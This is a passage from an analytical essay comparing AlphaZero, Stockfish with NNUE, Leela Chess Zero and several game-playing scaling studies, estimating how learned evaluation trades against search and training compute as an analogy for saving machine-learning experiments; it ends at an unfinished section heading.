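If AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions, the reduction at equal strength was more than a thousandfold, because AlphaZero could have searched less and still matched Stockfish. In a series of matches, Silver and colleagues reduced AlphaZero's time while Stockfish kept the full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, about 18 minutes per game, when it was examining about a ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. McGourty (2018) noted in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish won when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

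The two programs were therefore equally strong when AlphaZero examined between 10,000 and 30,000 times fewer positions. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of the thinking time, examining about 40,000 times fewer positions. These are the figures to compare with a saving in experiments per insight, because both measure how much less is needed to reach the same result. They are at least ten times the usual figure of a thousand.

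But the same matches show why the factors are so large. AlphaZero's whole lead in chess was worth about 52 Elo points, and it disappeared only when AlphaZero's time was cut by a factor of between 10 and 30. Each halving of its time therefore lowered AlphaZero's rating by only about 11 to 16 points on average. At such long time limits, extra search adds very little, so a small improvement in judgement can replace a huge number of positions, most of which were hardly worth examining.

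In the equivalent-runs calculation, too, a modestly better choice could be worth dozens of runs. A laboratory that saved 90 per cent of its experiments in this way could still get only slightly better results than one that ran them all. That would matter to a laboratory that wants much better results for the same money, but not to one that wants the same results for less.

The matches also don't show which part of AlphaZero produced the saving, because the two programs differed in evaluation function, move selection, search algorithm and hardware. The 2018 paper says only that AlphaZero "may" compensate for examining fewer positions by concentrating on the most promising lines, a hedge that McGourty noticed. The earlier preprint had argued that the search algorithm was important. MCTS averages the values found below a move, so errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out, whereas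 alpha-beta search takes maxima and minima and can carry the largest error to the top of the search tree. According to the preprint, alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with programs that used faster, handwritten evaluations.

### A network inside Stockfish

Less than three years later, a neural network made an alpha-beta program much stronger. On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish project added an evaluation function called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that programmers first developed NNUE for shogi engines, and that it runs well on ordinary processors.

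NNUE is fast because its later layers are small and its first layer can reuse work between successive positions in a search, which are nearly identical. The first layer adds up a set of learned weights for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program can subtract the weights for the knight on its old square and add those for its new one, instead of adding up the whole board again.

The developers trained the network to predict the scores that a moderate-depth search had given millions of positions. A single evaluation therefore approximates the result of such a search, much as AlphaZero's network learns to imitate its own search. Unlike AlphaZero's network, this one outputs only a value and no policy prior, so Stockfish kept using its existing rules to choose which moves to search first and which to skip.

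The project then tested the new evaluation against the old one:

| Time per game | Threads | Games | Wins, draws and losses for NNUE | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193, 27,264, 8,543 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756, 24,567, 2,677 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

These comparisons are much cleaner than AlphaZero against Stockfish, because both sides used the same search, processors and time. The full release, Stockfish 12, also included some retuning elsewhere in the engine. According to its release announcement, it typically wins at least ten times as many game pairs as it loses against version 11. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed.) The old evaluation kept falling further behind, and was about 250 Elo points weaker by the time the developers removed it in August 2023, according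 to the project's wiki, quoted in the Lichess post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*.

Stockfish examined fewer positions after the change only because each evaluation took longer. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the engine's speed roughly halved. On the 44 cores used in the 2018 match, half speed would be about 30 million positions a second, still 500 times AlphaZero's rate.

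Stockfish could also have used NNUE to search less while staying as strong as before. If we assume that each doubling of time adds 45 Elo points at these short time limits, a gain of 90 points is worth two doublings, so the version with NNUE could match its predecessor in a quarter of the time. Because it runs at half the speed, it would search an eighth as many positions. The saving would be larger if each doubling added fewer points, but a factor of eight is far below a factor of 10,000.

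### Stockfish against Leela

Stockfish's main rival for most of this period was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, with a large network guiding MCTS on graphics processors. The two have often met in TCEC's superfinal, a match of 100 games between the best two engines of a season. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists every superfinal that Stockfish has won. These are the ones against Leela:

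| Season | Dates | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | handwritten | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5–49.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | handwritten | 23, 61, 16 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | NNUE | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | 2020–21 | NNUE | 14, 78, 8 | 53–47 |
| 21 | 2021 | NNUE | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 |
| 23 | 2022 | NNUE | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | NNUE | 20, 64, 16 | 52–48 |
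| 25 | 2023 | NNUE | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 |
| 26 | 2024 | NNUE | 31, 52, 17 | 57–43 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | NNUE | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | NNUE | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 |

The list leaves out Seasons 15 and 17, in which Leela beat Stockfish. Each engine had therefore won two of their four superfinals before Stockfish switched to NNUE, and Stockfish has won all nine since.

NNUE is probably not the whole explanation. Stockfish had already won Season 18 with its handwritten evaluation. Adding NNUE gained about 90 Elo points in the project's own tests, but Stockfish's score rose by only one point in the next season. Leela was improving too, and a gain against an engine's own older version may not fully carry over to other opponents.

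The hardware also changed. *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC17*, by Haworth and Hernandez, describes separate qualifying routes in Season 17 for engines on ordinary processors and engines on graphics processors. Leela Chess Zero's records for Season 21 list four Nvidia V100 graphics processors. John Kominek reports in *TCEC S24 hardware*, a forum thread started by Domagała, that both kinds of engine have shared one machine since Season 23. They still use different parts of it, so the organisers' choice of parts affects the result. Bugs have also had a small effect. In Season 28, Leela lost a drawn position on time, and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes this to a probable fault in its time management.

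Over the nine matches since the switch, Stockfish scored 499 points out of 900, a consistent but modest lead of about 38 Elo points. Leela still plays at nearly the same level while examining far fewer positions, so AlphaZero's saving was not just a result of playing an outdated opponent.

In Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, Leela did not reach the superfinal. Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine that also combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE-style network, by 59 to 41. Leela had scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in the league stage, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a post on the engine forum TalkChess, discounts this result because the two played so few games. Both finalists examine a great many positions with a small, fast network.

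### Fewer positions, or more from each

An engine in a timed match uses all the time it needs for its moves, so the number of positions it searches depends mainly on how long each evaluation takes. AlphaZero searched few positions because its network was large and slow, but its evaluations were good enough to make up for the lost positions. NNUE's designers instead chose a network small enough to keep about half of the old engine's speed, and by 2020 this approach was at least as strong as AlphaZero's. Better learned evaluation made chess engines stronger in both cases, but only AlphaZero's came with a thousandfold cut in positions.

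Of the two designs, AlphaZero's suits research better when an experiment is expensive compared with thinking about it beforehand. Large training runs fit this description, since a laboratory can have experts study each proposal for hours, or have a language model analyse it at great length, for much less than the run would cost. This is a reason to expect that better judgement about large runs would lead laboratories to do fewer of them.

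Small runs are closer to Stockfish's situation. When a test takes a few minutes on one machine, running it may be better than deliberating, and improved judgement is then more useful for interpreting the results. A researcher who could tell early in a run whether a method will work, or learn from a failure what to change, would get more from each experiment but might well run just as many. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute also tends to use all of it, as an engine uses its allotted time, so even a large improvement in research taste could lead to better results from the same number of experiments.

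## Compute counted in full: training and the cost of each position

A count of positions ignores both the size of AlphaZero's network and the cost of training it. Here is the 2017 match counted in three ways:

| What is counted | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 | Comparison | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per move | 4.8 million | 4.2 billion | AlphaZero uses 875 times fewer | 80 thousand and 70 million positions a second; one minute per move |
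| Arithmetic per move | $1.45 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | $1.15 \times 10^{13}$ processor cycles | AlphaZero uses about 1,260 times more | Network of 20 residual blocks and 256 filters; 64 threads at 3 GHz; one cycle counted as one FLOP |
| Total compute for the match, including training | $10^{22}$ FLOP | $5 \times 10^{16}$ cycles | AlphaZero uses about 190,000 times more | As above, plus one training run; 100 games of 46 moves a side; Stockfish's development left out |

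AlphaZero examines a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but uses a thousand times as much arithmetic. The last row puts it at a disadvantage by attributing all of AlphaZero's training to 100 games and leaving out Stockfish's development, and both choices are debatable.

### The arithmetic behind one position

AlphaZero's network is convolutional. Each layer holds a set of numbers for every square of the board, and computes new ones from weighted sums over the three-by-three block of squares around it. For a board of $H \times W$ squares, a window of $K \times K$, and $C$ numbers per square going in and $D$ coming out, one layer takes

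$$2 \times H \times W \times K^2 \times C \times D$$

The 2 in the FLOP count comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight needs. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI measures training compute, counts these as two operations.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the same architecture as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero had 20 residual blocks, with two layers per block and 256 numbers (filters) per square. If AlphaZero was the same size, each layer takes 2 × 64 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 75 million FLOP, and the 40 layers together take 3.0 billion. The input and output layers add a few per cent.

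The hardware's peak speed gives a rough check on the estimate of 3.0 billion FLOP per position. AlphaZero evaluated 80 thousand positions a second on four TPUs, or 20 thousand on each. At the estimated rate, each chip did 60 trillion operations a second, about two thirds of Google's stated peak of 92 trillion. The true figure could therefore be at most about 1.5 times the estimate.

Stockfish searches 70 million positions a second on 64 threads, or about 1.1 million per thread. On a processor running at 3 GHz (an assumption, since the preprint gives no clock speed), that is about 2,700 cycles per position, including move generation and search management. One AlphaZero evaluation therefore takes about a million times as much arithmetic as one Stockfish position, so AlphaZero does more arithmetic per second even though it searches only 1/875 as many positions.

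AlphaZero was also the stronger player, and in the 2018 match it could have equalled Stockfish with between a thirtieth and a tenth of its time. Even with its time cut that much, AlphaZero would have done about 46 to 137 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish, at the rates Silver and colleagues reported for that match.

### Why operations and cycles compare only loosely

A FLOP on a TPU is a different unit of work from a cycle on an ordinary processor. The first-generation TPU multiplies 8-bit whole numbers in a grid of 65,536 identical units, so each multiplication uses very few resources. These aren't floating-point operations, but OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a survey of training runs, counts any addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, and the table does the same. An ordinary processor core has far fewer arithmetic units, but it can follow branching rules,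 look things up in memory and work out which moves are legal. Stockfish 8 spends most of its cycles on this kind of work.

Many server cores of that period could do up to 32 FLOP in one cycle when a program gave them long rows of numbers to multiply. Stockfish 8 mostly had no such rows, so it left this capacity idle. If we still count each of its cycles as 32 FLOP, AlphaZero's excess falls from 1,260 times to about 40. At equal strength, it falls to between 1.4 and 4.3 times, and the estimate is too rough to tell which program used more computing. Even so, the thousandfold saving in positions was nowhere near a thousandfold saving in computing.

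Money would be a better common unit, but the published figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments before the main run. The estimate is partly based on a statement that the hardware, which other DeepMind projects also used, had cost DeepMind as much as $35 million.

The NNUE tests avoid the problem of units because both versions of Stockfish ran on the same processors. The fourfold saving in time estimated earlier is therefore also a fourfold saving in compute.

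### What self-play cost

For chess, AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs for nine hours, taking 40 milliseconds over each move. If each TPU worked on one move at a time, that gives

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 9 \times 3{,}600}{0.04} \approx 4.05 \text{ billion moves.}$$

With 800 simulations per move, the network made about 3.2 trillion evaluations. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games, so the average game would have lasted 92 plies (46 moves by each side), a normal length for chess. The speed is also consistent with the match, because 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds is 20,000 a second, the same rate per chip.

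At 3.0 billion FLOP each, these evaluations add up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP. Adjusting the network's weights took far less. The team ran 700,000 training steps on 4,096 positions each, or 2.9 billion positions in all. By Epoch AI's rule, training on a position takes three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, so this part took about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Self-play, which generated the examples AlphaZero learned from, therefore accounts for more than 99 per cent of the training compute.

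This estimate covers one successful run, but AlphaZero also reused search settings that the team had tuned for AlphaGo Zero, and the 2018 paper mentions several independent training runs to check that the result was repeatable. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the published chess and shogi figures did not change between the 2017 and 2018 papers, while the training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days and the number of Go games from 21 million to 140 million.

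Epoch AI's total for AlphaZero is $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 90 times less than the count above. This gap exceeds even Epoch AI's widest error band, a factor of 31 in either direction, which it uses for entries it calls speculative. More likely, Epoch AI left out self-play. The preprint used 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network's weights. If each could do 180 trillion operations a second, Google's figure for a four-chip unit, and ran at 30 per cent of that for nine hours, together they would have done $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations. This matches Epoch AI's total, though the match may be a coincidence.

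Published figures for AlphaGo Zero differ in the same way. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In Epoch AI's table, the ratio is about 1,400. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, and it counted every pass through the network during training, which for AlphaGo Zero would include self-play. Before using a training figure from a database to estimate how much compute learned judgement takes, it helps to check whether the figure includes the compute used to generate the data.

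### When training is repaid

Let $T$ be the cost of training, $a$ the cost of a move for the trained program, and $b$ the cost of a move for its rival. Over $n$ moves, the trained program costs $T + na$ and its rival costs $nb$. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the trained program catches up after

$$n^* = \frac{T}{b-a}$$

moves. If $a$ is larger than $b$, it never catches up.

Counted in positions, $T$ is 3.2 trillion, $a$ is 4.8 million and $b$ is 4.2 billion. AlphaZero breaks even after about 770 moves, which is 17 games at 46 moves each. It would therefore have repaid its training early in the 100-game match. The full 875-fold saving takes far longer to appear:

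| Moves played | Stockfish's positions | AlphaZero's positions, with training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 3.2 trillion | 3.2 trillion | none |
| 4,600 (about one match) | 19 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 6 times |
| 100,000 | 420 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 113 times |
| 1 million | 4,200 trillion | 8.0 trillion | 520 times |
| 10 million | 42,000 trillion | 51 trillion | 820 times |

The break-even point hardly depends on the size of the saving per move. If the network had only halved Stockfish's search, it would still have broken even after about 1,540 moves. A larger saving matters mainly under heavy use, when training is a small part of the total compute.

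If one cycle counts as one FLOP, AlphaZero never makes up for its training compute. It uses more arithmetic per move than Stockfish, so its initial deficit of $10^{22}$ FLOP only grows. This is also true at equal strength, and remains true, though narrowly, if each cycle counts as 32 FLOP. Even if a fairer conversion put AlphaZero's arithmetic per move slightly below Stockfish's, offsetting the training would take a very large number of moves. Suppose AlphaZero needed a twentieth of its match-time arithmetic to equal Stockfish, about $7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per move, and that this was half of what Stockfish used under the new conversion. AlphaZero would then offset its training after about 14 million moves, or 300,000 games.

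Training need not take this much compute. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that does no search during training. Liu and Wang report that it reached roughly AlphaGo's level after five months on seven GPUs, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. AlphaZero needed 30 hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 150,000 TPU-hours, before it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The chips are different and "AlphaGo's level" covers several versions, so the sixfold difference in chip-hours is a poor measure of the difference in compute. Developers can also train a program for longer so that it needs less search later. Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Developers can therefore partly choose the combination of $T$ and $a$ in the break-even formula.

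### Stockfish's own fixed costs

A fair comparison counts the computation used to develop Stockfish as well as the computation used to train AlphaZero. Programmers set the weights of Stockfish's evaluation function partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. They submit proposed changes to the engine to Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play the changed engine against the current one. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, the project typically needs tens of thousands of games to accept or reject a change, and by June 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time on over 10 billion games.

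This works out at about 64 seconds of processor time per game. At a million positions a second, testing one change to Stockfish over 50,000 games could take about 3.2 trillion positions, as many as AlphaZero used in all the self-play from which it learned chess from scratch. If we also count the positions used to develop each program, AlphaZero has used fewer in total from its first move.

At 3 GHz, Fishtest's 20,200 years of processor time come to about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ cycles, about a fifth of AlphaZero's $10^{22}$ FLOP. Much of that testing came after Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero played, so the testing that helped produce that version must have taken fewer cycles. There seems to be no published total for Fishtest up to 2016. Stockfish also relies on human chess knowledge, which its programmers drew from centuries of play and which can't sensibly be measured in cycles.

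According to its release announcement, Stockfish 11, the last version with only a handwritten evaluation, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's lead in the 2018 match was about 52 points, although the two figures come from different opponents and probably different time limits. Stockfish's developers closed the gap largely by running many experiments that each used little compute, each testing whether one small change worked.

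### When the cost can be spread over later use

Companies routinely spread the cost of training a model over its later use. In 2018, OpenAI noted that most of the computing done with neural networks went into running them, so training a model could be a small part of the computing it uses over its lifetime. Spreading the cost this way is reasonable in principle, and AlphaZero's saving per position is real for anyone who already has the trained network.

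But later uses offset the training compute only if they happen and replace computing that somebody would otherwise have done. The million moves that would bring AlphaZero's saving up to 520 times count only if people want a million moves of that quality and would have used Stockfish to get them. If people analyse more games only because the trained program makes it attractive, the extra analysis may be worth having, but it doesn't reduce anyone's computing and so doesn't offset the training.

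The network also has to remain accurate. The rules of chess do not change, so AlphaZero's network evaluates a position as well now as it did in 2017. A predictor of machine-learning experiments would probably lose accuracy sooner, because researchers keep changing their methods and the size of their models. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 experiments purely to train a predictor, and each run chosen by the predictor is then worth 16 random ones, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7 and 100 proposals. Each choice saves 15 runs, so the laboratory needs about 670 choices to make up for the training runs. If the predictor is out of date after 500 choices, it has saved 7,500 runs, which is fewer than the 10,000 used to train it.

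If the laboratory already has 10,000 results on file from earlier projects, it needs compute only to train the predictor, and the saving starts almost at once. AlphaGo's first policy network was likewise trained on existing records of games that people had played online. Researchers would still need records that include failures as well as successes, with enough detail for a model to learn why each experiment turned out as it did.

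Even then, running fewer experiments saves compute only if predicting a result takes much less compute than running the experiment. That is likely for large training runs, but AlphaZero used far more compute to evaluate each position than Stockfish did.

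## Controlled experiments that trade training for search

AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish cannot show how much of the thousandfold saving came from its neural network, because the two programs differed in too many other ways. Stockfish's NNUE tests were better controlled, since they changed only the evaluation function. But they compared just two evaluation functions, so they measured a single gain and not the rate at which better evaluation replaces search.

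Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They trained four networks on the same self-play games and gave each the same search algorithm and five seconds per move. The networks differed in layer type (AlphaGo's older convolutional design or a newer residual one) and in whether policy and value had separate networks or shared one. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and sharing one network added about 600 more, partly because one network runs faster than two, for a total of about 1,200. Measuring how much search such a gain could replace would require varying the amount of search as well.

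### The Hex study

Jones ran an experiment of this kind with Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and rate everything else against it.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The limit on training compute rose from $10^{12}$ FLOP on the smallest board to $10^{17}$ on the largest. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair, with a search of 64 positions per move.

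On every board, as training compute grows, the best agents start near random play, improve steadily and level off at perfect play. During the steady improvement, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which means a score of 70 per cent against an agent trained with half as much (Jones rounds this to two thirds). Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

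Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 position per move to 512. At equal strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search compute, until the search was down to a single position. Since $\log_{10} 15$ is about 1.18, this means

$$\text{search compute} \propto (\text{training compute})^{-1.18}.$$

Jones found that a network with two layers of 512 neurons was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Each evaluation takes about 500,000 FLOP. Suppose an agent with this network took $10^{15}$ FLOP to train and reaches a certain strength with 300 evaluations per move, or $1.5 \times 10^8$ FLOP. With $10^{16}$ FLOP of training, it would need only 20 evaluations per move, or about $10^7$ FLOP, to reach the same strength. Another tenfold increase in training would reduce this to 1.3 evaluations, leaving almost no search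 to save. At this rate, a thousandfold cut in search would take about 350 times as much training, but a cut that large is beyond the range Jones tested.

Training and search compute trade at a nearly even ratio, but the absolute amounts are very different. In the example, the first tenfold increase in training adds $9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP and saves $1.4 \times 10^8$ FLOP of search per move, so it breaks even after about 64 million moves. Jones had expected search compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's suggested explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

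The measured rate covers the policy prior and the value together, because more training improves both. The rate may also depend on Jones's setup. For reasons Jones could not explain, the exploration constant $c$ that worked best was about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work, so these searches relied less on the prior than usual.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for similar regularities in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Players have at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, because in Pentago they place a piece and then rotate a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained networks 4 to 256 neurons wide and repeated each training run with six random seeds.

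They gave each player $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$, defined so that its expected score against player $j$ is

$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

The Elo rating is then $400 \log_{10} \gamma$. With ample training, strength grew as a power of network size, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Along the frontier of best agents, it grew as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. They worked out the exponent for Jones's data as well:

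| Game | Compute exponent | Elo gain from ten times the training | Expected score with twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

Jones had noticed that the Hex results resemble a simple contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent would win two thirds of the time. If this held generally, training would help about as much as making more random attempts. But the contest implies an exponent of 1, so it doesn't fit Connect Four or Pentago. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponent is larger for Hex, but suggest it may be because of the game itself or because Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

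They also compared larger networks directly with longer searches. Fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes played each other with the same compute per move, so agents with larger networks got fewer simulations. The smallest agents had up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Strength rose with network size at first, but the trend broke down for the larger networks. When every agent had more compute per move, the trend held up to larger sizes. AlphaZero and NNUE balance network size against search differently. A laboratory faces a similar choice when it decides how long to study each proposal before running anything, and more study would presumably stop being worthwhile at some point there too.

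If the same law held for chess and Go, a network up to a hundred times larger would have made AlphaZero stronger for the same training compute. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because the games and the type of network differ. They also note that a smaller network leaves time for more search during play.

### Common positions, and games where larger networks do worse

A network doesn't improve equally on all positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in AlphaZero's games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the counts followed Zipf's law, with the frequency of the $n$-th most common position roughly proportional to $1/n^\alpha$ and $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.0. At $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. Random play produces a similar pattern,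 because all games start from the same position and then branch out.

In Connect Four, the networks' errors were smallest on the most common positions and grew steadily as positions became rarer. The common positions are also the hardest to search, because they come early, when most of the game is still ahead. An alpha-beta solver needed exponentially less time as positions became rarer. Training therefore helps most where search takes the longest, and search can handle the rare late positions where the networks' errors are largest. This may not carry over to research, where the experiments for which a predictor has few precedents could easily be the ones that need a lot of compute.

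In Checkers and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds), larger networks played better up to a certain size, then worse. The decline did not come from nearing perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger. In both games, players keep removing pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions are among the most common in training. The larger Oware networks had lower errors on these endings but higher errors on openings. The largest one improved on openings early in training, then got worse.

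This is a bad trade, because even an unguided search can handle most endings. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that agents retain the endings because their results never change during training, whereas the value of an opening shifts as the agents improve. Removing late positions from the training data does not solve the problem in Oware, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers. Still, a predictor of experiments could fail in a similar way if routine runs dominated its training records and it became worse at judging the unusual proposals that matter most.

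### Go with little or no search

Removing search shows how much a trained network can do alone. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and its raw network, which plays the move with the highest prior, at 3,055. By the Elo formula, the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full system.

The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. If the final version, with twice as many blocks, was half as fast, it ran about 10,000 simulations in five seconds. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, so each doubling added 160 Elo points on average. In AlphaZero's chess matches with reduced time, each halving of the time lowered its rating by only 11 to 16 points. The games are different and chess has many more draws, but we would expect this difference if the first simulations add far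 more strength than later ones.

On the other hand, the raw network was only 89 points weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched on 176 GPUs. One evaluation by a better network nearly replaced the older program's entire search. But AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which search chose every move, so it still depends on a great deal of earlier search.

Search also matters less in some tasks than in others. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) varied how much MuZero searched with the same trained network, and found that longer searches helped far more in Go than in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari games with a program that acts directly from its policy network.

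Training can also use much less search, but AlphaZero's usual method has trouble with this. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a little search makes the choice of move worse. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random from the prior has an expected value of 0.2. A program that uses two simulations to try the two most likely moves never tries the good one, so it gets 0.

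They draw the moves at random from the prior, without repeats, then weigh each move's value together with its prior and the random number used in the draw. In the example, the good move is among the two drawn about 49 per cent of the time, so the expected value lies between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how much weight the values get. As long as the values are correct, the method never does worse on average than the prior alone.

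Danihelka and colleagues trained agents for Go on a 9×9 board with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move. Their method clearly improved on earlier ones when training used few simulations. However, every agent used 800 simulations per move in testing, so the result doesn't show that an agent can play well with two. *MiniZero* (2023) notes that more simulations can still help with this method, especially when the program needs to look further ahead. It proposes starting training with very few and saving most of the simulation budget for the end.

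### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking at any replies.

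The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may also exploit tactical mistakes that humans miss. The play also involved some search. When the network rated its top five moves as near-certain wins, it tended to switch between winning plans, so the team had Stockfish choose among those moves.

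Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. The Elo ratings were:

| Engine | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Playing with the policy alone takes one evaluation per move, while playing with the value alone takes one for each legal move, or about 30. Each row uses networks from a single engine, so it measures fairly cleanly what search adds. AlphaZero gained 693 points in going from the policy alone to 400 simulations, and Leela, which started with a better policy, gained 566.

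Comparing the rows gives an idea of how much search a better network can replace. With about 30 evaluations, Leela was only 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400, about 13 times as many. But Leela's network is much larger. If each of its 15 blocks has two layers, as AlphaZero's do, it has about 160 million weights to AlphaZero's 27.6 million, and each evaluation takes roughly six times as much arithmetic. Leela would then use about half as much compute. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between engines, because the training methods also differ.

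The researchers' own transformer was rated 2,299 in the tournament, 636 points below Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling it from there added only 40. Computing the training scores took Stockfish 8,864 days on a single thread. In that time, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, and played better than the transformer.

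Later networks do better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents transformers that the Leela team designed for playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these beat their own networks of similar size while using less compute. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level on its policy alone. The paper's own test against a person was a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2,100, which is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. Engines with search are still the strongest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a list whose scale is not comparable with Lichess's.

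### What it costs to get more training data

These experiments show that learned judgement and search can replace each other at a measurable rate, at least within one game whose rules never change. Training data was also almost unlimited. Jones's agents on the 9×9 board could train on up to two billion samples, and the fastest reached nearly perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card.

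A predictor of machine-learning experiments learns from finished experiments, which require far more resources than games do. Suppose that a laboratory has 10,000 results on file and that Hex's rate applies to the number of results, so that having ten times as many would cut the number of experiments needed later by a factor of fifteen. The laboratory would first have to run 90,000 more experiments, and it would save that many only after completing work that would otherwise have taken about 96,000. There is no particular reason to expect Hex's rate in research, but even at such a favourable rate, experiments run only to train the predictor would take a long time to save an equal number of later experiments.

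## Self-play training: whether better selection compounds

Running experiments only to train a predictor is a slow way to save experiments. AlphaZero also had to generate its own training data, but it chose the moves in its training games using the network it was training, so each improvement in the network made the next batch of games better to learn from. A research loop could similarly use a predictor to choose experiments, then train the predictor on their results. If the gains compounded, a predictor that saved few experiments at first could eventually save many.

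### One turn of the loop

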